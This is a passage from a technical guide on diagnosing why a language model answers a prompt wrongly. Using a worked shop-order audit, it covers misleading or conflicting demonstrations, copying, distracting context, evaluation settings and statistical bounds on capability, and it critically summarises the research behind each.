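| State the operation in words | Add "Subtract any discount before adding tax" | Probably 88 |
| Compare many orders | Run orders with and without discounts | Errors mostly on discounted orders, each equal to items plus tax |

Removing the demonstrations is the most direct test of whether they did harm. If the model then answers 88, it can handle the discount without them. If it still answers 110, it ignores discounts for some other reason, such as an unclear instruction or a missing capability. But demonstrations also show the form of the answer, so without them the model may write a sentence that the scorer can't read.

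The new demonstration rules out "add tax", which would give 66 for an order of 60. Its discount differs from the one in the test order so that the auditor can recognise copying. A model that reuses the demonstration's 25% discount will answer 82.50. If it answers 88, the demonstration helped, but perhaps only because it was new. The uninformative replacement is the control for this, because swapping in any new demonstration may change the result. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that performance can fall even after edits that leave a demonstration's answer valid, or that change its input and recompute the answer to match.

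Stating the operation in words tests whether the model can use the missing information in another form, but it also reveals part of the method. If the model answers 88 both when this sentence is added and when the demonstrations are removed, the instruction and demonstrations may have caused the error together. This calls for a crossed design, which tests each version of the instruction with and without the demonstrations.

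The firm can check whether errors cluster by comparing orders with and without a discount. In a hypothetical run of 200 orders, the model gets 51 of the 60 discounted orders wrong (85%) and 7 of the other 140 (5%). The model could have learned from the examples to leave out the discount, or it could be unable to calculate discounts. The wrong answers can help distinguish these causes. If 48 of the 51 equal the items plus tax, the model is skipping the discount. If they are scattered around the right answers, it is probably attempting the calculation and getting it wrong.

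### The rule a model prefers before it sees any evidence

When two rules fit the examples, the model may strongly prefer one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. It then tested the models on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length or punctuation. On tasks about pairs of texts, the original model tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning.

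The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. With no intervention, the instruction-trained version followed it on 30.5% of the test texts. An instruction raised this by 24.2 points, meaningful label words by 24.4 and a short explanation after each demonstration by 33.8. Replacing half the demonstrations with ones that ruled out the other feature added 21.1. For the original model, those replacements added 18.6 points, but the instruction lowered the figure by 2.4. These models are long obsolete, but the experiment shows why one failed correction doesn't rule out the demonstrations as the cause. The model may favour the wrong rule so strongly that a few counterexamples aren't enough.

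Tong and colleagues made a similar comparison in October 2026 with two much newer models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. The models had to name the sport that the researchers had assigned to each country. One pool of ten demonstrations used distinctive national sports, which point to a single rule. The other used sports that have some link with the country but fit several rules. Both pools were tested on the same countries. This table gives the accuracy.

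| Demonstrations | Qwen3-30B, ambiguous | Qwen3-30B, identifying | Qwen3-235B, ambiguous | Qwen3-235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 60.2% |

Going from two to eight ambiguous demonstrations barely helped the smaller model and didn't help the larger one. On a second task, matching companies with people such as their founders, eight identifying demonstrations gave 99.0% and 84.5%, against 82.0% and 64.8% for ambiguous ones. Each figure comes from only about 170 prompts, and the two pools contain different sports and people, so some of the gap may be due to the particular pairs. Identifying demonstrations also did better in the arithmetic experiment, which doesn't have that problem.

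### Demonstrations that contradict one another

If somebody forgot the tax in the second demonstration, items of 50 would give 55 but items of 40 would give 40, and no single tax rule would fit both. The auditor can find this fault by recalculating each answer from the contract. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because the second customer might be exempt from tax. If so, the demonstration should state the exemption.

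One bad demonstration can seriously mislead a model even when good ones outnumber it. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to work out which operation a question mark stood for. One prompt gave 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then asked for 6 ? 3. Three demonstrations show addition and one shows subtraction, so the expected answer is 9. In another task, the models had to learn invented words for colours and objects. The four models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), which is small by current standards.

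The researchers confirmed that the models needed the demonstrations. Without any, accuracy was 32–42% on the operations, about the same as guessing among three options, and 3–8% on the invented words. With four correct demonstrations, it was 82–99% across the two tasks. They then corrupted one demonstration out of four, six or eight, trying every position. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and it still fell when the other seven of eight demonstrations were correct.

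When corruption turned a right answer wrong on the operations task, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operations would do so about half the time, so the models weren't just confused. How much accuracy fell also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position, although each demonstration carried the same amount of information.

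To diagnose a conflict, the auditor can correct the suspect demonstration, then restore the error and move the demonstration through each position. Reordering alone proves little, because models can be sensitive to order even when all the demonstrations agree. The auditor can account for this by comparing how much the answers vary when the corrupted demonstration is moved with how much they vary when a correct one is moved through the same positions.

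### Demonstrations that contradict the instruction

A prompt may ask for the amount due after discounts but include a demonstration with items of 60, a 25% discount, 10% tax and the answer 66, which leaves out the discount. For the order of 100, following the instruction gives 88 and copying the demonstration gives 110. As with two conflicting instructions, the auditor can run each part alone and then both together. If the instruction alone gives 88 and the demonstration alone gives 110, the answer to the combined prompt shows which one the model follows. If it follows the demonstration, correcting the demonstration's answer to 49.50 should remove the error.

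Whether a model follows the instruction or the examples depends partly on what the instruction covers. *JEDI* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns from demonstrations in its input. When the instruction didn't say in which order to handle the objects, the controller followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of trials. When the instruction stated an order and the demonstrations showed the opposite one, the controller completed the instructed order in 78.8% of trials, compared with 45.0% for a simpler version of the system. These results come from robots rather than text models, but it is worth testing a text model in the same way, using the same examples with an instruction that states the disputed detail and with one that omits it.

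More demonstrations can also make a model accept an unusual use of notation. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B between 1 and 50 sums written with × but answered as addition. At first, each added demonstration could change the probability of the correct digits a lot, but this effect faded as more were added. When the sign varied at random between ×, / and −, the probabilities kept jumping even with many demonstrations. The experiment used one fixed question, so it is weak evidence of how often either prompt would fail. The results suggest that a model may learn a new convention if the sign is misused consistently, but that inconsistent misuse may keep disrupting its predictions however many demonstrations it sees.

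### Copying instead of learning the method

A model may also copy a demonstration's numbers or steps without working out whether they apply, even when the demonstration is excellent. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For each test problem, they retrieved closely related problems with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model of the time, and put up to three in the prompt. Accuracy fell for every model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, one demonstration lowered it by 1–5%, and three lowered it by 4–8%.

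In one case, the demonstration and the new problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration split them into two groups with sums of around 18 to help keep the difference between two numbers small. The model reused this step in the new problem, which was about divisibility by 22, where the step didn't apply. In another case, the demonstration banned any two neighbours, and the model applied that ban to a new problem that only banned three in a row.

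The researchers separate two places where copying can occur. Let x be the problem, D the demonstrations, z the model's working and y its answer. Then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D).

A demonstration can affect a model's working, the answer it draws from that working, or both. To test this, Wang and colleagues let two models write their working with a demonstration present, then removed it before the models answered. This replaces the last term with p(y | x, z). Accuracy partly recovered but stayed below the level the models reached without any demonstration, so the demonstration had probably harmed the working too. These are 2025 models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a newer model may copy less.

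For the shop order, the auditor can change a demonstration's numbers while keeping its rule. If changing the demonstration from 50 → 55 to 70 → 77 also changes the model's wrong answer from 55 to 77, the model is copying the number. A long demonstration may also cause errors because of its length, so the auditor should compare it with an equally long solution to an unrelated problem.

When a task asks for one of a few labels, models often copy a label from the demonstrations. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight. This is another kind of omission, since none of the eight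 demonstrations rules out "always answer cat". When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on the words they had seen and less than 0.2% on "dog". If a model never gives one of the possible answers, the auditor should check whether any demonstration does.

### Do models learn from the answers or just recognise the task?

All these tests assume that models use the answers in their demonstrations, an assumption researchers have disputed since 2022. Min and colleagues found that year that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely lowered accuracy. This suggests that demonstrations mainly show the format and the possible answers, and that the model then performs a task it already knows. But in 2023, Wei and colleagues reported that large models, unlike small ones, could follow labels that were consistently flipped, with positive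 reviews labeled "negative" and vice versa.

The two results are compatible because random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model loses little by ignoring them, whereas flipped labels follow a consistent new rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tests the two cases separately and finds that all the models it tested could learn a flipped rule, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters.

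*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on tests of eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Its main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more informative. On a set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% without demonstrations, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The flipped demonstrations therefore raised the share of flipped answers from about 10% to 52.6%. That is a large effect, but not enough to show that the model reliably learned the new rule. The prompt still asked for the sentiment of the review, so the flipped demonstrations also contradicted the instruction.

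Eight demonstrations may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned flipped labels but needed substantially more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona.

Using labels with no prior meaning keeps the model's existing knowledge of the labels from competing with the demonstrations. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment with six demonstrations, they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class but kept the label. This lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 2.87, which divides the odds by about 18 (e^2.87). Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the log-odds by only 0.08, so these models used the pairing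 of sentences with labels. When the labels were ordinary words, the models' preference depended partly on the demonstrations and partly on the meanings of the words. That would explain why a model can do well when the demonstrations are labeled at random and still learn new labels.

Not every kind of model does this. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two audio models followed the required answer format just as well after the researchers shuffled the labels among the recordings. Further tests suggested that the models took the format and the possible answers from the demonstrations but mostly ignored which recording went with which answer.

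The recent evidence therefore suggests that models combine learning and recognition, in a balance that depends on the model, the task and the labels. Most of this evidence comes from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, so an auditor who uses a larger model should test it directly. For the shop prompt, they can change the demonstrations' answers from 55 and 44 to 50 and 40, then run an undiscounted order of 100 with 10% tax. An answer of 100 shows that the model is using the demonstrated answers. If it still answers 110, it is probably relying on the instruction or on what it already knows about tax.

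### Tracing an answer to a single demonstration

With dozens of demonstrations, the auditor may want to know which one determined the answer. Input attribution methods score how much each part of the prompt contributed. The simplest is erasure: remove one demonstration at a time and see how the probabilities change. For demonstration i, a version that compares the two candidate answers is

Sᵢ = [P(88) − P₋ᵢ(88)] − [P(110) − P₋ᵢ(110)],

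where P is the probability with all the demonstrations and P₋ᵢ the probability without i. Suppose the prompt contains one discounted order, and that removing it lowers the probability of 88 from 0.90 to 0.10 and raises that of 110 from 0.05 to 0.85. Its score is 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60. An undiscounted order should score near zero.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether input attribution methods find a demonstration that is known to be decisive. In one task, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", and only "vvv → vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. Each prompt had at least ten demonstrations, one of them decisive. The researchers trained six models on the tasks and used only prompts that the models answered correctly.

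Erasure was generally the best method, but it often missed the decisive demonstration because the models had default rules. Without that demonstration, Gemma-2-2B almost always chose the same rule in several tasks. In one, it got 98% of the answers right when that rule was correct and 2% when the other was. Each rule was correct in half the prompts, so in about half of them removing the decisive demonstration did not change the answer. Erasure ranked that demonstration first in 50% of cases, compared with 92.2% on the letter-adding task, where the default was weaker.

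A low score therefore means only that the model didn't need the demonstration for this answer. The demonstration may still be informative, so the auditor should repeat the test on an item where the model's default rule gives the wrong answer. Removing one demonstration at a time can also miss the effect of two that show the same operation, because either can make up for the loss of the other. Removing both would reveal their effect.

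Gradient methods estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the prompt. They still worked well with 50 or 100 demonstrations but tended to do worse on larger models. Another method, asking the model which demonstration helped most, worked better on larger models, at least on some tasks, but got worse as the number of demonstrations grew.

All the methods did badly when the model wrote out its steps. In a test with Gemma-2-27B, erasure ranked the decisive demonstration first in only 11.3% of cases, about the same as guessing at random among ten. It assigned 82.1% of the total score to the model's own steps. This makes sense because those steps already contained what the model had taken from the demonstrations, and Ye and colleagues scored only the final answer, after the steps were in place. An auditor who deletes a demonstration should therefore have the model rewrite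 its steps from the start.

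## Testing for distracting context

In the version of the shop audit where the goods cost 240.00, the amount due is 233.28. Suppose the model answers 100.00, the total of the customer's older order, but answers 233.28 once the auditor deletes that order. The deletion removed a number the model could copy, shortened the prompt, and moved the order under audit closer to the instruction, so the model may have been distracted, but the test can't separate these effects.

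### Four effects that deletion can't tell apart

People use "distraction" for four different effects. Irrelevant content may interfere with the task. A longer prompt may be harder regardless of what was added. The relevant text may be in a place where the model uses it poorly. Or the added text may be misleading, either because it is false or because the model applies a fact about another case to this one. Deleting the added text can fix the failure in all four cases, so the auditor needs other edits to tell them apart. The table applies when the older order is between the instruction and the order under audit, and only one effect is present.

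| Effect | Delete the older order | Replace it with neutral filler of equal length | Move the order under audit next to the instruction | Mark the older order as a separate purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant content | Correct | Correct | Probably still wrong | Probably still wrong |
| Length | Correct | Still wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| Position | Correct | Still wrong | Correct | Still wrong |
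| Misleading evidence | Correct | Correct | Uncertain | Correct |

The filler should be dull text, such as delivery terms. It can also repeat the suspect number in a harmless role, such as "warehouse 100". *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) did this with school maths problems, putting the numbers from a misleading clause into a clause of the same length that had no bearing on the calculation. In a related control, one clause of padding lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 when they wrote out their reasoning. A result for one clause doesn't show that thousands of words would be harmless.

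Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) provide an example of these comparisons in *The Powerless Noise*. They gave Llama-2, an old and small model, a question, a passage containing the answer, and up to 18 other passages. Each passage was about 100 words long.

| Added passages | Place of the passage with the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Next to the question | 56.5% |
| 14 random | Next to the question | 58.7% |
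| 14 random | In the middle | 33.7% |
| 14 random | Farthest from the question | 35.5% |
| 14 on a similar subject, without the answer | Next to the question | 41.4% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with 14 random passages than with none, so length did no harm here. Moving the answer to the middle lowered accuracy by 25 points, although the passages were the same. Replacing the random passages with ones on a similar subject lowered accuracy by 17 points at the same length and position. Comparing only the first row with the last would have shown a 15-point fall, but not which effect caused it.

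### Adding one irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, the first benchmark of irrelevant context in maths problems. The researchers started with 100 school problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They kept every original sentence, added one from a template, and checked by hand that the new sentence was acceptable English and left the standard solution unchanged. They produced 58,052 problems by varying the added sentence's topic, the names in it and the size of its number.

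In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age. In the added sentence, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago. This makes him only 14 years older than Claire, which is odd, but the answer from the original sentences is still 24.

For at most 18% of the problems that the models could solve without the extra sentence, they still answered correctly whichever sentence was added. This measure is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole problem. If a problem had 40 versions and a model got each right 95% of the time independently, it would pass only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). The size of the irrelevant number made little difference, but it mattered how much the added sentence's wording overlapped with the problem's.

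Shi and colleagues tested Codex and GPT-3.5, which are both long obsolete, but two of the results are still useful for diagnosis because they fit distraction better than a missing capability. When the models generated 20 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for up to 99.7% of the problems, so the models could nearly always find the right calculation. Accuracy also improved when the prompt told them to feel free to ignore irrelevant information.

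### Choosing the wrong path or miscalculating

A distracted model might use the wrong quantities, or use the right ones and make an arithmetic mistake. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, GSM-DC, to separate these errors. A program creates a graph in which each node is a quantity and each link connects a quantity to one needed to calculate it. The program picks the path that leads to the answer, then adds a chosen number of distractor nodes off that path. Distractors may depend on quantities on the path, but no quantity on the path depends on them, so they can't change the answer. Finally, the program turns the graph into sentences.

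In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets of one chain, and the Science Park has one more than that of another chain. The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has of those supermarkets, and the task is to find the number of meat markets. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 4 × 4 = 16 becomes 1. The problem also gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and defines the number of seafood shops as a sum of three quantities, but neither is needed for the answer.

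The benchmark scores a solution's path as right if it uses every necessary quantity and no others. It scores the steps as right only if all the calculations are correct too. With five-step problems, increasing the distractors from one to fifteen lowered the share of solutions with correct steps from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues also fit the error rate with a power law,

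error ∝ m^δ,

where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The last figure doesn't match the accuracies, because 15^0.49 is about 3.8 and would take a 57% error rate well above 100%. The safer conclusion is that more distractors did more damage on longer problems.

The clearest evidence on the two kinds of error comes from a model with about a billion parameters that the researchers trained themselves. The table uses the two reported scores to divide the model's solutions to problems with distractors and up to 15 steps.

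| Training problems | Wrong path | Right path, wrong step | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 58.7% | 5.4% | 35.9% |
| With distractors | 25.3% | 1.5% | 73.2% |

Most failures therefore came from taking a wrong path. Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors also disrupt arithmetic, since the model trained without them made more errors on the right path. But the rows compare two differently trained models on the same kind of problem. Showing that distractors cause miscalculation would require comparing the same model's errors on the right path with and without distractors.

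That comparison exists for fully correct solutions, which the model trained without distractors produced for 82.0% of the clean problems and 35.9% of those with distractors. Irrelevant content may not be the only cause of the drop. Each distractor also lengthens the problem and, because the program shuffles the sentences, pushes the relevant ones apart. Replacing the distractors with neutral filler would show how much of the drop is due to length and position.

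An auditor can make the same distinction by reading the model's working. In the shop audit, a model that starts from 100.00 is using the wrong amount. A model that correctly writes 240.00 × 0.81 but gets 196.40 instead of 194.40 has miscalculated, and deleting the older order is unlikely to help.

### Text written to resemble the question

Many applications produce prompts that are much longer and messier than a school problem with one extra sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on NoisyBench, which combines 11 datasets covering document-based question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chat history, and with "hard negatives", which are texts that resemble the question but aren't supposed to help answer it. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8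 on the questions alone to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with chat history and 48.0 with hard negatives.

These are harmonic means, which give low scores extra weight. The ordinary averages for the first and last conditions are 80.2 and 57.0, a fall of 23 points instead of 30. The fall varied widely between tests. The score dropped from 74.8 to 25.2 on a test of customer service for a shop, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

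Length alone probably doesn't explain the results. The chat histories were the longest texts on average, but hard negatives did more damage to most of the models. When Lee and colleagues mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant, scores fell more than with any single kind. Position also matters, since models tended to answer the last message in the chat instead of the question when the question came before the chat history.

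The bigger doubt is whether the hard negatives left the correct answers unchanged. For the document tasks, the researchers used misleading passages from the original datasets. For the other tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives. A language model then checked that each text was consistent with the question and didn't reveal or imply the answer. This removed 2.7% of the samples, and the paper describes no human check.

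The filtering prompts seem to have been written for something else. They describe the distractor as an "incorrect option" and require it to be of the same type as the correct answer, so if the answer is a date, the distractor must be one too. Long documents could hardly meet that requirement, yet almost all of them passed. Neither prompt has the model answer the question with the added text included, which would be the obvious way to check whether the answer had changed.

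One of the paper's own failure cases suggests that the added text was sometimes relevant to the question. In the question, two parents, Noor and Miguel, refuse to sign a permission slip, and the model has to say who strictly obeys their husband. The expected answer is that there isn't enough information. The added text tells stories about the same two people. According to the model's reasoning, in one story Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view, while Miguel decides things jointly with his wife. The model chose Noor and was marked wrong. The story doesn't fully support that answer, since accepting a view once isn't strict obedience, but it is relevant. A model's reasoning on the version without stories also refers to an instruction that each document "advocates for one specific option". If the prompt did contain that instruction, it encouraged the model to use the stories.

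The question comes from BBQ, a test of social bias, on which Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5. Some of that fall may come from the model reasonably using new information, and the published results don't show how much. The mathematics scores are safer evidence of harm, because a document about related concepts can't change the answer to a self-contained problem. On AIME, hard negatives lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 76.0 to 41.4. A tester who wants to rely on the other datasets could give people a sample of the questions with the added text and compare their answers with the answer key.

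### Correct and misleading evidence together

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using short texts that each make a single claim. For example, if the question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the correct text gives the 2015 figure. A second text gives the 2016 figure, correctly dated, so it is true but about a different year. A third presents the 2016 figure as the 2015 wage, which is false. Both misleading texts therefore support the same wrong answer. Two people independently reviewed each of 150 sampled questions, and for 149 both judged that all the requirements were met.

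Six models answered 959 multiple-choice questions in eight conditions: with no evidence, with each text alone, and with the correct evidence and one misleading text in either order. The table shows how often a model switched to the wrong answer that the misleading text supported. It covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without evidence, and the last two rows cover only those it had also answered correctly with the correct evidence alone.

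| Misleading text | True, but about another case | False, about this case |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| After the correct evidence | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Before the correct evidence | 1.4% | 38.1% |

Comparing the columns is similar to marking the older order as a separate purchase, because the wrong figure stays the same while the case it belongs to changes. But the texts also differ in whether they are true, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the label. Including the correct evidence almost eliminated errors from the true text, but not from the false text when the false text came first. Both texts followed the question, so the first text was also the closest to it, and either its order or its closeness could explain the effect.

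Some of the switches probably came from lucky guesses. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model got right under three different orders of the answer options. The switching rate fell from 27.7% to 17.6% for the true text and from 71.1% to 57.9% for the false text. One model, OLMo-2-13B, also raised the table's average for the true text from 20.6% to 29.3%. All six models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may do better.

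The researchers also asked the models, in separate requests, whether the true text applied to the question. The models correctly said that it didn't in 62.4% of cases. In those cases, they still chose the text's wrong answer 20.3% of the time when it was the only text they had. So even if the shop model correctly says that the older order is irrelevant, it may still have used that order in its calculation.

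Telling a model to use only applicable evidence can also look more successful than it is if an auditor counts only the misled answers. With the true text alone, this instruction cut misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now said in 77.9% of cases that they had insufficient information, as they had been instructed to. With correct evidence alone, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

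### When the settings create the effect

Distractors can seem to help. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random documents sometimes made models better at finding an answer in the prompt. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the result with the original settings, which limited outputs to 15 tokens (fragments of text) and left out the chat template, the markers that show a model where a user's message begins and ends. The instruction also asked for at most five tokens and offered a "no answer" code. Mazuryk and colleagues then changed these settings one after another. The table shows Llama-3's accuracy when the passage with the answer was always next to the question.

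| Settings | No random passages | 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat template added | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Output limit also raised to 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Instruction also simplified | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Depending on the settings, the same random passages appear to raise accuracy by 53 points, lower it by 32, or barely change it. With the original settings and no random passages, 73.6% of outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction, and nearly all of those were wrong. With the chat template, Llama-3 wrote fuller answers, which the output length limit cut off more often when there were more passages. Under the final settings, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly for all five models tested. With a different wording of the instruction, one of them, Qwen2.5, still scored 2 points higher with random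 passages than without.

This also weakens the earlier comparison of length, position and content, because those Llama-2 results came from the original settings. The arithmetic is sound, but the effect sizes may differ under other settings. The objection applies less to NoisyBench, which let models produce their longest possible output, and to *MISLEADQA*, which restricted the output to one letter, which can't be cut short. An auditor should still repeat the comparison with a second wording and a generous output limit before concluding that the added text caused the failure.

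Several faults can occur in the same experiment. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) added encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news to school maths problems until they filled up to 90% of the text a model can take in. The number of correct answers fell by 55.9% on average. But the added text was extremely long as well as irrelevant, and the prompt introduced it as context "you may find useful". The models gave no answer about 30% of the time, and each test used a fresh sample of only 56 problems. The experiment shows that these prompts were hard for the models, but it doesn't show that irrelevance was the reason.

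### Distraction or a reasonable inference?

The best-known dispute about distractors concerns GSM-NoOp, a set of problems from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. Each problem contains an added clause that seems relevant but is supposed not to affect the solution. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, which the researchers took as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning logically.

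The argument depends on the clause being irrelevant. In a constructed problem, a shop sells 40 lamps on Friday and 50 on Saturday, and the question is how many lamps it sold, with an intended answer of 90. The table shows how to judge a model that subtracts five because of an added sentence.

| Added sentence | How to judge the answer 85 |
|---|---|
| Five of Saturday's lamps were blue. | Distraction: colour doesn't affect the number sold |
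| Five of Saturday's lamps were scratched. | Probably distraction, though some people might leave out damaged goods |
| Customers returned five of Saturday's lamps on Sunday. | A reasonable reading if "sold" means sales that were final |

People normally expect every detail in a maths problem to matter, and Shi and colleagues point out that in most benchmarks every detail does. A model that subtracts the returned lamps may be following that convention, so it would be unfair to call its answer a failure of reasoning.

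*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest on frontier models from 2026, supports this objection. When its author removed problems in which the added clause might affect the calculation, accuracy fell much less. The author concludes that the models had mostly reasonably judged that the extra information might be important. GSM-NoOp is therefore poor evidence about current models' ability to reason. The older models may still have been distracted by some clauses, even if others reasonably misled them.

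Matched filler can't show whether a model was distracted by a sentence or interpreted it sensibly. If a model does worse with "five were returned" than with "five were blue", the meaning of the sentence must be the cause, because the length and the number are the same. But a distracted model and a sensible reader would both be more likely to subtract returned lamps than blue ones.

The auditor can tell them apart by adding a sentence that rules out the other reading, such as "Returned lamps still count as sold." If the model now answers 90, it had probably made a reasonable inference from an unclear question. If it still answers 85, it is using a number that the added sentence makes irrelevant. As with other clarifications, the auditor should also try a control sentence, such as "Returned lamps go back to the warehouse."

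The auditor can also change the irrelevant number. If changing five returned lamps to seven moves the answer from 85 to 83, the model is using that number in its calculation. If the answers vary without a pattern like this, the sentence may be disrupting the model's work in some other way. If colleagues who see only the prompt also subtract the returns, the problem is ambiguous.

In the shop audit, the older order could also lead to a reasonable mistake. The prompt doesn't explain why that order is there, so "the total" might mean what the customer owes for both orders, which is 233.28 + 100.00 = 333.28. If a model gives this answer, the firm should state in the prompt that only the new order counts. An answer of 100.00 is harder to defend, because no sensible reading of the request makes the older order's amount the total for the new one.

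## Establishing that the model lacks the capability

Suppose the auditor has defined "total", corrected the demonstrations and deleted the older order, and the model still answers 230.40 when the amount due is 233.28. Adding the two discounts together would give that answer, so this model may be unable to combine them correctly. One valid success would show that it has the capability under at least one condition, but how strongly failures suggest that it lacks the capability depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for a success, and nobody has looked yet.

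A success is valid if the model did the task instead of guessing or taking a shortcut. A guess will almost never match 233.28 to the cent, but on a question with four options, 20 random guesses will include at least one right answer 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.75²⁰). Even a valid success doesn't show that the model is reliable. A model that combines discounts correctly one time in 50 is of little use to a firm that audits thousands of orders.

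### Searching for a success

For the order with goods at 240.00, two discounts of 10% and tax at 20%, a thorough search has six parts:

1. Confirm that the task is solvable. A colleague who sees only the prompt should be able to work out 233.28, and the scorer should accept it.
2. Isolate the suspected step. Ask only for the price after both discounts, which is 194.40. A model that adds the discounts will answer 192.00.
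3. Reduce unrelated demands. Drop the required output format, the other documents and anything else that the step doesn't need.
4. Supply tools and room. Let the model write out its working, raise the limit on the length of its output, and try a calculator.
5. Sample repeatedly, using more than one wording.
6. Vary the difficulty. If the model manages one discount but not two, whatever the prices, the problem is combining them. If it manages 200.00 but not 187.35, the problem is probably the multiplication.

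It is often quicker to give the model all the kinds of help at once. If the model succeeds, the auditor can remove one kind at a time to find out which ones it needed. If it still fails, there is less reason to test each kind separately.

Even a good search can miss a capability. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. The networks had already formed a general method, but memorised answers interfered with it until further training removed them. Better prompts may not remove such interference, which is why elicitation can include training.

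### What repeated failures rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 100 failures in 100 attempts, p is 0.0295, or about 3%. If the true success rate were higher than that, a run of 100 failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

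| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five failures therefore rule out very little. The bound also applies only under the conditions tested, so a bound from a hundred failures with one prompt doesn't apply to a better prompt. If the auditor makes 20 attempts with each of five wordings and all fail, the bound on the average success rate across the wordings is 3%, but the bound for any one wording is 14%.

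The attempts also have to be independent. At temperature zero, 100 runs of one order may provide little more evidence than a single run. Testing 100 different orders once each gives a bound on the average success rate for orders of that kind, which is usually what the firm wants to know.

### Demands that hide an ability

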